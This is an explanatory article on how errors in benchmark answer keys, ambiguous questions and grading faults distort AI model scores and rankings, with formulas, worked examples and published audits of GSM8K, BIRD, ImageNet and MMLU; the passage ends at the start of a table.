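# Ranking AI models when the answer key is partly wrong

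## Answer keys, their errors and the idea of a missing gold standard

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks for comparing models. Its makers record an answer to each question, evaluators run many models over the whole collection, and a leaderboard ranks the models by how often their answers match the recorded ones. Developers use these rankings to choose models and guide training. But audits keep finding large numbers of wrong answers among the recorded ones, even in benchmarks that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision of a set of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A leaderboard doesn't show whether the recorded answers are right, so the practical problem is to find out how much the ranking would change if the wrong ones were corrected.

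### How a score comes about

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the recorded reference answers make up the answer key, or key. The key is a list of letters in a multiple-choice benchmark and a list of numbers, names or phrases in a short-answer benchmark. Open-ended tasks often have no such key. Graders mark them against a rubric, a written set of criteria, which can also be wrong.

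A grader, which can also make errors, then compares the model's answer with the key. The grader may be a few lines of code that check whether two letters match. On FrontierMath, the model submits a small computer program that returns the answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none if it is wrong or missing. When a right answer can be worded in many ways, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them, tells evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check such graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

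The marks go into a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a matrix of 90 models and 997 items for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. A cell holds 1 if the grader found that the model's answer matched the key and 0 if it did not. A 1 is usually described as a correct answer, but neither the grader nor the person reading the table knows whether the answer was correct.

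The average of a model's row is its measured accuracy, the figure shown on leaderboards. Its true accuracy is the share of items it would get right under a perfect key and a faultless grader. Nobody can observe true accuracy directly, and the two figures can differ for years because benchmark makers seldom revise a key after release. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors from GSM8K and other sources into later benchmarks whose makers had copied the old items, sometimes in many generated variants. One annotator's mistake can therefore lower models' scores on several leaderboards.

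### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults

GSM8K has examples of all three flaws that Truong and colleagues looked for.

One item asks for the total that four girls collect for a carnival. Alexandra collects $430, and Kim collects $320 more than Alexandra. Sarah collects $300, and Maryam collects $400 more than Sarah. The four amounts are $430, $750, $300 and $700, for a total of $2,180. The recorded answer is $2,280 because whoever wrote the solution added Maryam's lead of $400 in place of Sarah's $300. This is a key error, meaning that a right answer exists but the key holds a different one. A model loses the point if it adds correctly and gains it if it makes the same mistake.

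In another item, Ezra reads twice as many books in an hour as Ahmed. Ezra has read 300 and decides to read 150 more, and the question asks how many the two have read altogether. The answer in the key is 675, which assumes that Ahmed read half of Ezra's new total of 450. If Ahmed stopped after the first hour, at 150 books, the answer is 600. Both readings are defensible because the wording is ambiguous, but only 675 is marked correct.

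Grading can go wrong even when the question and the answer key are both correct. In its summary of the same research, the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model that answers "$4.00" when the grader accepts only "4". A very similar error occurred on a question about popsicles and ice cream bars that cost seven dollars in total. Models that wrote $7 got a 1, but models that wrote $7.00, following the question's notation, got a 0. The grader took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it also failed models that ended by repeating a figure from the question.

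A "flawed item" is any item that a benchmark cannot score fairly, which covers all three cases. The key error rate, *e*, is the share of items whose recorded answer is wrong although a right one exists. Confusing the two produces very different figures for the same benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned a sample of 300 GSM8K items in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, correcting the key of one and removing 26 as badly written. Truong and colleagues report that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items had flaws, of which about 28 were grading faults and one was a wrong key. An "error rate" for GSM8K could therefore be 0.3%, 9% or 30%. The samples and reviewers differed, and Vendrow and colleagues inspected only items that at least one model had missed, but most of the spread comes from what each count includes.

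Sorting errors into types also takes judgement. One item in a high-school mathematics test begins "A curve is given parametrically by the equations" but gives no equations, only four multiples or sums of π to choose from. Vendrow and colleagues discarded it as ill-posed, while Truong and colleagues classified it as having an incorrect answer key. The first label is more useful because no change to the key could make the question answerable. Since studies can classify the same flaw differently, comparing their published error rates requires reading their definitions.

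### What each flaw allows in the way of repair

The flaws should be kept apart because they call for different work. When the key is wrong, someone corrects it and the item stays in the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues did this for a question that begins by stating that there are 14 bags of cookies and ends by asking how many bags there are, for which the recorded answer was 2. If the evaluators kept the models' answers, they can rescore them without running the test again. If they kept only the 1s and 0s, they can correct only some of the scores. Every old 1 becomes a 0, because the model gave what is now a wrong answer, but an old 0 stays uncertain, because the model may have given the right answer or made some other mistake. This alone is a good reason to follow the international network's advice to retain full logs, with the models' outputs as well as their scores.

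Correcting a single entry in the answer key can't fix an ambiguous item. The simplest solution is to drop the item, as Vendrow and colleagues generally did, though this makes the benchmark smaller. For reading-comprehension questions, where a passage often supports several phrasings of the answer, they added accepted responses by hand. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, does something similar with "lenient scoring", which accepts both the corrected label and the original. This suits a photograph that really does show two things, but where the original label is plainly wrong, models still get credit for repeating it.

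An editor can also rewrite an ambiguous question. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 24 problems that experts had fixed in 17 tasks of BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, and records whether each fix changed the question, the answer or both. One task had asked for a correlation without making clear whether to use expression levels, fold changes or p-values. Rewriting keeps the item's subject matter but makes it a different question, so every model has to run on it again.

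A grading fault requires a change to the grader, not to the question or the key. One better rule for comparing numbers can correct dozens of items at once when the grader is rerun on the stored answers. These faults are hard to notice because a reviewer who reads only the question and the key will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to read the models' answers too.

### Random error and bias

Even with a perfect key, measured accuracy would differ slightly from true accuracy, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions its makers might have asked. This random error shrinks as the number of items grows. The usual measure of it is the standard error, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an introduction to a February 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST, defines as the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the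 number of items. For a model that gets 90% of items right, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 items and 0.3 points with 10,000.

Errors in the answer key bias scores, and a larger benchmark of the same quality does not remove that bias. If the key is wrong on 5% of items, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95%. With ten thousand items the standard error is about 0.2 points, but the score is still 5 points too low. The same distinction applies in epidemiology, where a systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the point about benchmarks graded by a language model, where more items will overcome the error from sampling items but not the error from the grader.

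Errors in an answer key bias a strong model's score downward, even when they are slips scattered at random across the benchmark. The model would have earned nearly all of the affected points under a correct key, so the errors can only take those points away.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone ranked language models. They evaluate a new diagnostic test on patients whose condition has already been determined, usually by an older test that also makes mistakes.

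Suppose 1,000 people take an old test for some disease, and suppose for the moment that the truth about each of them is available.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Old test negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. A gold standard is a reference that researchers treat as free of error, with sensitivity and specificity both assumed to be 100%. Real gold standards make some errors. Some conditions can be confirmed with certainty only by autopsy, so doctors use the best test that is safe and practical for living patients. Gold standards also change.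 An X-ray examination with injected dye was the standard for detecting tears in the wall of the aorta until magnetic resonance imaging proved better.

Suppose researchers mistake the old test for a gold standard and use it to judge a new test that is perfect. Of the 135 people the old test called positive, the new test finds the disease in only the 90 who have it, so its apparent sensitivity is 90 out of 135, or 67%. It seems to miss a third of all cases, but the 45 people it seems to miss are false positives from the old test.

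A benchmark puts its key in the place of the old test and the model in the place of the new one. The better the model, the larger the part of its apparent mistakes that really belongs to the key. The medical terms carry over as well. Take all the answers that one model gives, and let the "condition" be that an answer is right. Prevalence is then the model's true accuracy, sensitivity is the share of its right answers that earn a 1, and specificity is the share of its wrong answers that earn a 0. A grader that rejects "$4.00" lowers sensitivity. A key error lowers sensitivity when the model is right, and lowers specificity when the model repeats the key's mistake. Together they give

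measured accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

With a true accuracy of 90%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the model's expected score is 86.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the bias, the expected score minus the true accuracy, as (1 − specificity) + true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 2), which is −3.5 points here. The bias does not depend on the number of items, so adding more items would not reduce it.

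The same terms apply to the answer key. If the "condition" is that a recorded answer is wrong, its prevalence is the key error rate *e*, and any procedure for spotting wrong answers, human or automatic, has its own sensitivity and specificity.

All of this arithmetic needs the truth columns of the table, which the answer key was supposed to supply, but the key is partly wrong. People can recheck the items, but they make mistakes too, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. In the 1960s and 1970s epidemiologists began to work out how to estimate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity from several fallible tests with no gold standard among them. They came to use latent class models, a tool from the social sciences that infers a hidden category from several observations. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene did the same for raters,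 using the pattern of their disagreements to estimate how often each rater errs and which answer is probably right.

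## How key errors change scores and when they change the ranking

A wrong answer in the key takes points from some models and gives points to others. The ranking changes only if the models' results on the affected items differ enough, and a short formula gives the difference required.

### Where the points come from

Leave ambiguous questions and grading faults aside for now and divide a benchmark into two parts: the sound items, whose recorded answers are right, and the items with a key error. The sound items make up a share 1 − *e* of the whole. A model earns a point on a sound item by answering correctly, which it does on a share *a* of them. On an item with a key error it scores only by giving the same wrong answer as the key, which it does on a share *r* of those items, its wrong-key agreement. So

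measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *r*.

Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of a test's 1,000 items, and a model gets 92% of the correctly keyed items right and gives the key's wrong answer on 5% of the others. It earns 874 points on the 950 correctly keyed items and 2.5 on the other 50, for a score of 87.65%. If it also answers 92% of those 50 correctly, its true accuracy is 92%, and the key errors lower its score by 4.35 percentage points.

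Wrong keys account for a larger share of a model's apparent failures when the model is strong. This model appears to fail on 12.35% of the items, and 4.75 of those points, or 38%, come from items with a wrong key. For a model with the same *r* that gets 55% of the sound items right, the same 4.75 points are a tenth of its apparent failures. *Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025) describes this problem for MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages. PaLM-540B averaged 55% on it, but recent models average more than 90%, so any faults in the test data now make up a much larger share of the few problems left unsolved.

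### When the order survives

Suppose that key errors fall at random, so that a model is as accurate on the affected items as on the rest. It then gets a share 1 − *a* of them wrong. Suppose also that whenever a model is wrong on such an item, its answer coincides with the key's wrong answer at a rate *q* that is the same for every model. Then *r* = *q*(1 − *a*), and the score becomes

measured accuracy = *eq* + *a* × (1 − *e*(1 + *q*)).

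This is the epidemiologists' formula for a fallible test, with a sensitivity of 1 − *e* and a specificity of 1 − *eq*. The term *eq* is the same for all models, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from another:

measured gap = (1 − *e*(1 + *q*)) × true gap.

Every gap shrinks by the same factor, and no two models change places.

The value of *q* depends mostly on the format of the questions. When the answer is a free-form number, two wrong answers rarely coincide, so *q* is close to 0. With four options and wrong choices spread evenly over them, *q* is 1/3. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so *q* is 1. If 5% of the key is wrong, a true lead of 3 points shrinks to 2.85, 2.8 and 2.7 points in the three formats, respectively. Even a four-option test with 30% of its key wrong keeps 60% of every gap. Key errors reverse the ranking only if the factor is negative, which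 requires the key to be wrong on more than half of the items in a true-or-false test or more than three quarters in a four-option test. Shrinkage matters in practice because a smaller gap is harder to tell from random noise.

### A ceiling on honest scores

Under the same assumptions, a model that never makes a mistake scores 1 − *e*, and no model should score higher except by luck. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that scores 97% must have matched the key's wrong answer on at least 40% of the affected items, even if it answered every sound item correctly, because (97 − 95) / 5 = 0.4. In general, a model that scores *m* must have an *r* of at least (*m* − (1 − *e*)) / *e*. A high minimum suggests that the model learned the key or learned from data with the same mistakes.

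The test depends on an accurate estimate of *e*, as the BIRD benchmark shows. BIRD systems translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random items from BIRD's development set by hand and judged 34% of the reference queries incorrect. Their automatic auditing system estimated about 37% for the whole set. The ceiling would then be 63% to 66%, yet scores on the BIRD leaderboard exceed 80%. If the items behind those scores have a similar error rate, a system at 80% must agree with the key on at least 41% to 46% of the faulty items.

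Some of that agreement may be learned, but it can also have other causes. The errors that Zhou and colleagues counted include ambiguous questions, where a system can choose the key's interpretation without having seen the key. BIRD's graders also compare the results of two queries rather than the queries themselves, and a faulty query in the key sometimes returns the right result by coincidence, so a correct answer still gets the point. A score above the ceiling is therefore a good reason to read the model's answers on items with known key errors, but it doesn't prove that the key leaked.

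### When the order reverses

A common *q* is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that model A is better than model B on the sound items, but B repeats the key's mistakes more often. B gets the higher score when

*e*(*r*_B − *r*_A) > (1 − *e*)(*a*_A − *a*_B).

The left side is what B gains on the items with key errors, and the right side is what A gains on the sound ones. With 5% of the key wrong, a one-point lead for A is easily lost:

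| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items | 92% | 91% |
| Wrong-key agreement (*r*) | 5% | 30% |
| Points from sound items | 87.40 | 86.45 |
| Points from items with key errors | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Measured accuracy | 87.65% | 87.95% |

B leads by 0.3 points because it gave some of the same wrong answers as the key. B could still be the better model over all the items, but only if its accuracy on the affected items were more than 19 points higher than A's. B repeats the key's mistake on 30% of those items, so its accuracy there is at most 70%. A's would then have to be below 51%, even though A got 92% of the sound items right. That would be strange, but it could happen if key errors cluster in one subject.

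Dividing both sides by 1 − *e* shows that key errors can wipe out a lead on sound items of up to *e* / (1 − *e*) times the difference in wrong-key agreement.

| Key error rate | *r* differs by 10 points | *r* differs by 25 points | *r* differs by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
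| 30% | 4.3 points | 10.7 points | 21.4 points |

In the most extreme case, where one model repeats all of the key's mistakes and the other repeats none, a 5% error rate in the key can overturn a lead of at most 5.3 points. Errors at that rate can change the order of models with similar scores, and people often consult a leaderboard to compare such models.

### Why some models repeat the key's mistakes

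One reason a model may match the key's errors is that it was trained on data with the same errors. Dataset makers often label one large collection and then split it into training and test sets, so both contain the labellers' habitual mistakes. A model that learns those mistakes in training will repeat them on the test and be marked correct.

Contamination has a similar effect. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model may memorise the wrong answers along with the right ones, which pushes *r* towards 100%. Memorising also raises its accuracy on the sound items. Correcting the key removes the undeserved points on the items that had errors, but the model's score on the sound items stays inflated.

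A stronger model is right more often on the affected items, so it has fewer chances to repeat the key's mistake. The shrinkage factor already includes this effect, which cannot reverse the order of two models by itself as long as *q* is the same for all models. But some key errors, like the faulty addition in GSM8K's carnival question, are easy mistakes to make. A weak model might make the same mistake where a strong one would not, and *q* would then be higher for the weak model.

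### Labels damaged on purpose

The cleanest test of the formula is to spoil part of a benchmark's key and score the same answers again. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) did this in an appendix to *BigO(Bench)*. In one task of their benchmark, a model reads a program and states how the program's running time or memory use grows with input size. An automatic measuring procedure supplies the labels, and human reviewers agreed with it on 84% of a sample for time and 82% for memory. To test whether errors on that scale could reorder the models, the researchers altered labels at a target rate of 15%. They replaced a label with a random class or moved it one class slower or faster.

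Under random replacement, every model lost between 13.7% and 14.3% of its running-time score, and none of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The formula predicts nearly the same loss. The test set has eleven classes of running time, so *q* is 1/10 if the replacements spread evenly over the ten other classes. With 15.1% of labels changed, a model that starts at 60% should then lose 14.1% of its score.

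The researchers also tested a second task, in which models write programs of a required complexity. They reversed 3% of the verdicts on the models' own programs, matching the rate at which rerunning their measuring procedure gave a different result, and then reversed 15%. Across both tasks and all three kinds of damage, at most 3 of the 45 or 66 model pairs changed order, with one exception.

The exception was shifting the memory labels one class down, which swapped 9 of 66 pairs. Most programs in that test use either a fixed amount of memory or memory in proportion to the input, and the shift relabelled many of the proportional ones as fixed. Llama 4 Scout tends to underestimate memory use. Before the shift, 59.7% of its wrong answers were one class below the label, against 40.9% for Qwen3 32B. After the shift, Scout's score rose by 5.0% of its original value and Qwen3's fell by 6.7%. A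 score can rise only if the model matches the damaged labels more often than it matched the original labels on the same items, so the experiment shows the effect of a difference in *r*. Qwen3 still ranked above Scout because it had started well ahead, at 47.7% against 37.4%. The swaps happened among models with closer scores.

A key error rate larger than the gap between two models' scores is not enough to discredit their order. A wrong label is wrong for every model at once, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Chambon and colleagues measured this by randomly damaging running-time labels. The difference between two models' scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.57 points when both models faced the same damaged labels, and of 1.52 points when each faced its own. Across the various kinds of damage, treating errors as separate for each model overstated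 this variation by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the BIRD leaderboard no longer measures what it is meant to, because a third of the reference answers are wrong while 1 to 3 percentage points separate the top systems. Those figures alone don't discredit the ranking, because they don't show whether some of the top systems repeat more of the key's errors than others.

The experiment has three limits. It added errors to labels that were already imperfect, so it compares an imperfect key with a worse one. It also changed labels by simple rules that ignored the individual programs, whereas real key errors cluster on tricky items and on items the key's writer tends to misjudge. Finally, no model had trained on labels from this measuring procedure, so the experiment excludes the most obvious reason for *r* to differ.

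### Errors that models have learned

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, is useful for studying learned errors because its training and test labels came from the same process. The classic study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged example that the researchers sent for review. Of the 50,000 ImageNet images then used as a test set, the workers rejected the labels of 2,916 and agreed on a replacement for 1,428. When the researchers put in the 1,428 new labels, dropped the other 1,488 images and ranked 34 published models again, the order was essentially the same.

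They found the same for 13 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but that was a very weak test. The corrections affected 54 of 10,000 images and gave new labels to only 18. By the reversal condition, 18 wrong labels cannot overturn a lead of more than about 0.2 points.

On the 1,428 relabelled ImageNet images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet-large, a large model, fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last place to first. The larger models had matched more of the wrong labels and fewer of the right ones. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes better from the training images. They also note that designers had tuned newer models to do well on these test labels, and their data cannot separate the two causes.

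The choice of images may have exaggerated the reversal in ranking. For ImageNet, the flagging algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions, and an image counted as correctable only if workers preferred the algorithm's proposed label. Models that tend to give the same answers as a ResNet-50 had an advantage on these images, and they may include ResNet-18, which is from the same family.

To test how common these images had to be before they changed the ranking of the whole test, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of relabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when that share reached 9%, up from 2.9% in the full set. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after a rise of about 5 percentage points. The bigger models tended to stay ahead throughout on the original labels, so anyone choosing a model by its measured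 score would then have picked the worse one.

The full set probably contains more errors than the algorithm caught. Experts who examined a sample of unflagged images found a clearly better label for 3.2% of them. Combined with their verdicts on flagged images, this suggests that roughly 5% of ImageNet's test images need a different label, which is well above 2.9% but short of 9%.

ImageNet-Hard is a harder test of the effect of corrections because more of its labels are wrong. It consists of images that a strong classifier got wrong, and a classifier can appear wrong because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared the labels in the half that comes from ImageNet with new human labels and found that the key had no correct answer for 32% of the images. The study then scored 103 classifiers against corrected labels in several ways. For the best model, lenient scoring, which still accepts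 the old label, raised accuracy on this half from 62.5% to 70.5%. On a sample of the whole benchmark, with corrections from two AI judges, the rise was 10.5 points. Strict scoring, which accepts only classes that people found in the picture, raised the score from 64.3% to 65.3%.

That one-point change is the net result of two larger changes. Under strict scoring, 26% of the best model's answers that had been marked wrong became right, adding about 9 points, while 13% of those that had been marked right became wrong, removing about 8. The old key had given the model credit for naming things that were not in the picture. Roughly 22% of the images in this comparison had no correct answer in the old key, so the model's wrong-key agreement was near 40%. A key can therefore contain many wrong labels even when correcting it barely changes a model's score.

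The ranking of the 103 classifiers changed less than the error rate might suggest. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both and 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree. Between the original and corrected rankings, it was 0.90 on the sample of the whole benchmark, so about one pair in twenty swapped. It was 0.93 under strict scoring of the ImageNet half, where models in the top ten moved by up to two places, which could be enough to change the winner. Tau gives every pair equal weight, and many pairs among 103 models are too far apart for any plausible correction to reverse, so a high value for the whole field is weak evidence about the first two places.

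### Large moves in rank

Corrections have changed rankings much more on text-to-SQL benchmarks such as BIRD. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier audit by Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller selection from BIRD, and in 62.8% of those in a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. Correcting the errors moved systems by up to nine places on the leaderboard. Such shifts are unsurprising given the reversal condition. When 52.8% of a key is wrong, the multiplier *e* / (1 − *e*) is 1.12, so a system that agrees with the wrong answers 10 points more often can make up a deficit of 11 points on the sound items. Where leading systems are 1 to 3 points apart, an equal difference in *r* is enough to reverse their order.

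The nine-place shift is the largest and isn't typical. Error rates in published audits of BIRD's development set range from about 7% to about 50%, largely because researchers define an error differently. The lowest rate would reduce the multiplier to 0.07. Such corrections also cover ambiguous questions and faulty databases, so wrong keys may not account for the whole shift.

The most dramatic case is GSM8K, where Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the benchmark was revised. Wrong answers in the key are very unlikely to have caused this, since they affected only about one of the first 100 items. Correcting one answer in a hundred changes a model's score by at most one point, which could move it past almost all the other models only if nearly all the scores were within two points of each other. Grading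 faults, which affected 28 of the first 100 items, are a more plausible cause.

Grading faults affect scores differently from key errors because they can depend on a model's style. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses the point. A grader that rejects 15.0 when the key is 15 penalises only the models that write numbers that way, and it can do so on dozens of items. If one of two equally good models loses 20% of its right answers like this and the other loses none, their scores can differ by nearly 20 points.

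A grading fault that affects all models alike changes the ranking much less. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, passed faulty programs because it ran too few tests. According to Chambon and colleagues, an extended version, HumanEval+, cut reported scores by up to 19.3–28.9%, but the ranking barely changed, and the few swaps were between models that had nearly equal scores before.

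## Estimating the error rate from a checked sample

The simplest way to estimate *e* is to draw items at random, have experts work out the answers, and count how often the key is wrong. This method requires no assumptions about the models and assumes only that the experts are right.

### Drawing and checking the sample

Auditors should write down what counts as an error before they see any items, since the definition can change the measured error rate severalfold. They then use a random number generator to pick items from the full list, including those that every model gets right. Two experts answer each question without seeing the key, because seeing an answer tends to make it look plausible. If both match the key, the item passes. Otherwise, a third expert compares their answers with the key and decides whether the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or one of the experts made a mistake.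 Items that nobody can settle go in a separate category, so that readers can compute the error rate with and without them.

Suppose the experts find 12 wrong keys in 200 items. The estimate is 6%, but another 200 items would have given a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, allows for this. With *p* for the share found, *n* for the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

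(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here the interval for the error rate is about 3.5% to 10.2%. If two models differ by 25 points in how often they match the wrong keys, key errors can overturn a lead of 0.9 points on the correctly keyed items at the lower end of the interval and 2.8 points at the upper end. Halving the width of the interval requires checking about four times as many items. For example, 48 errors in 800 items would give 4.6% to 7.9%.

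A sample can contain no errors even when the full answer key has some. If 3% of a large benchmark's key were wrong, a random sample of 100 items would still contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Finding no errors in 100 items is therefore evidence against error rates above roughly 3%, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for a sample of *n* items is about 3/*n*. The 95% Wilson interval, which is two-sided, has an upper limit of 3.7%.

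### Why suspicious items give the wrong rate

A random sample lets auditors estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark, even if most of the items they check turn out to be fine. Auditors who only want to find errors are right to look first where strong models disagree with the key, but the share of errors among those items is a poor estimate of the share in the whole benchmark. In VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, ten people answered each question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that at most three of the ten gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, but on 53% of those that every model failed. An auditor who checked only the failures would have put the rate of such questions about four times too high. Similarly, Truong and colleagues report that up to 84% of the items they flagged were truly flawed, which measures the accuracy of their flagging method rather than the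 benchmark's error rate.

To estimate the error rate of a whole benchmark, an auditor can sample items from every part of it, multiply each part's error rate by that part's share of the benchmark, and add up the results. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We Done with MMLU?* for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. They drew 100 random items from each subject regardless of its size, so they had to reweight. More than 9% of the 5,700 sampled items had flaws. After reweighting, the estimate for the whole of MMLU was 6.49%, so the subjects with the highest error rates must have been smaller than average.

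An audit in *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, shows why the error rate is hard to estimate when a group of questions is left out of the sample. The audit, with Claude Opus 5.5 as reviewer, upheld objections to 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 65 of the 107 that all twelve models missed, and none of a random 60 that all twelve solved. Pooling these groups gives 125 out of 612, or 20%, but that figure reflects the choice of questions more than the quality of the benchmark. Reweighting can't fully correct it, because the audit included none of the questions that the four leaders all got right but some weaker model missed. Finding no errors in 60 questions is also compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, so if all twelve models solved 2,000 questions, as many as 100 more faulty ones could be among them.

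### Correcting a fallible detector

Software can check a whole benchmark, which experts can rarely do. An automatic detector raises some false alarms and misses some real errors. If experts have measured how often each happens, simple algebra converts the share of items flagged as wrong into the true error rate.

The true positive rate is the detector's sensitivity to wrong items, and the false positive rate is 1 minus its specificity. Every flag is either a hit or a false alarm, so

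flagged rate = *e* × true positive rate + (1 − *e*) × false positive rate.

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if the key were perfect. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for errors the detector missed. If the two rates in the denominator are equal, the detector is no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero.

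Zhou and colleagues used the correction with SALUS, their tool for auditing text-to-SQL benchmarks. Four language models from three companies each write a query for every question. SALUS then applies 44 simple rules, each of which votes that the recorded query is right or wrong, or abstains. Some rules compare the queries' results, some compare their structure, and others check the question for cues such as "how many", which usually calls for a count. A statistical model estimates each rule's reliability from the votes alone, then selects the 250 items it rates most likely to be right and the 250 it rates most likely to be wrong. Small decision trees trained on those 500 items estimate how reliable each of the four models is on each kind of query. The final verdict combines the models' votes, weighted by their estimated reliability, with a direct prediction from the features of the recorded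 query. On 200 random BIRD items with 68 errors, SALUS flagged 62 of the errors and 15 correct items. A plain majority vote of the four models flagged 60 of the errors and 25 correct items.

SALUS flagged 571 of the 1,534 items (37.2%) in the revised development set that the BIRD team released in November 2025. On the hand-checked sample, SALUS had a true positive rate of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.09. The correction gives an error rate of (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09), or about 37%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%. The corrected rate is close to the raw one because misses and false alarms are nearly equal, at 5.1% and 5.7% of the benchmark.

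### What the detector adds

Scanning the whole benchmark with SALUS barely narrows the estimate of its error rate. For the release before the revision, hand-checking 200 items found 68 errors, which gives an error rate of 34% with a Wilson interval of 28% to 41%. Running SALUS over all 1,534 items and applying the correction gives 39%, with an interval of 33% to 45%. The correction uses a true positive rate estimated from the 68 known errors and a false positive rate estimated from the 132 sound items, and scanning more items doesn't make either rate more certain.

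Reweighting the sample to match the full release's share of flagged items makes better use of the same data. In the sample, 62 of the 77 flagged items (81%) were wrong, as were 6 of the 123 unflagged ones (5%). SALUS flagged 42.8% of the full release, so the estimated error rate is 0.428 × 0.81 + 0.572 × 0.05, or about 37%, with an interval of roughly 32% to 42%. This is higher than the hand count because the sample had a smaller share of flagged items than the full release. The method works only if the hand-checked items are a random sample of the same benchmark, since the share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. Auditors who know the detector's sensitivity and specificity from another source can use the Rogan–Gladen correction instead.

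Even then, rates measured on one release may not hold for another. On the older release, SALUS had a true positive rate of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.11. If Zhou and colleagues had applied those rates to the revised release, they would have estimated an error rate of 33% instead of 37%. The rates may have changed by chance, or because the BIRD team fixed some of the easier errors and left the harder ones.

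The correction works much better on a benchmark with many wrong answers in its key than on one with few. Suppose 3% of a key is wrong and a detector has SALUS's latest error rates. It flags 11.3% of the items, and more than three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The false positive rate of 0.09 was measured on 132 sound items, so the true rate could easily be 0.07 or 0.11, and the estimate would then be 5.5% or 0.4%. The same error on BIRD would move the estimate only to 38% or 35%. When the flagged rate is below the assumed false positive rate, the formula returns a negative number, which usually means that the key's error rate is too small for this detector to measure.

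A cleaner benchmark needs a detector with hardly any false alarms, even if it misses many errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes one. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 MMLU items and found 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on all 63 that the researchers could resolve. This method caught only 34 of 85 wrong keys already known from the MMLU audit, a true positive rate of 40%. With false alarms near zero, the formula reduces to dividing the detected error rate by the true positive rate. The detected rate is 63 in 5,406, or 1.2%, and 1.2% / 0.40 is about 3%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the 85 known errors are typical, but it is plausible next to the 6.49% reported by Gema and colleagues, who also counted badly written questions.

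### What published audits counted

Published error rates for well-known benchmarks range from a few per cent to well over half. The audits differ in which items people checked and what they counted as an error.

| Benchmark | Items examined | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
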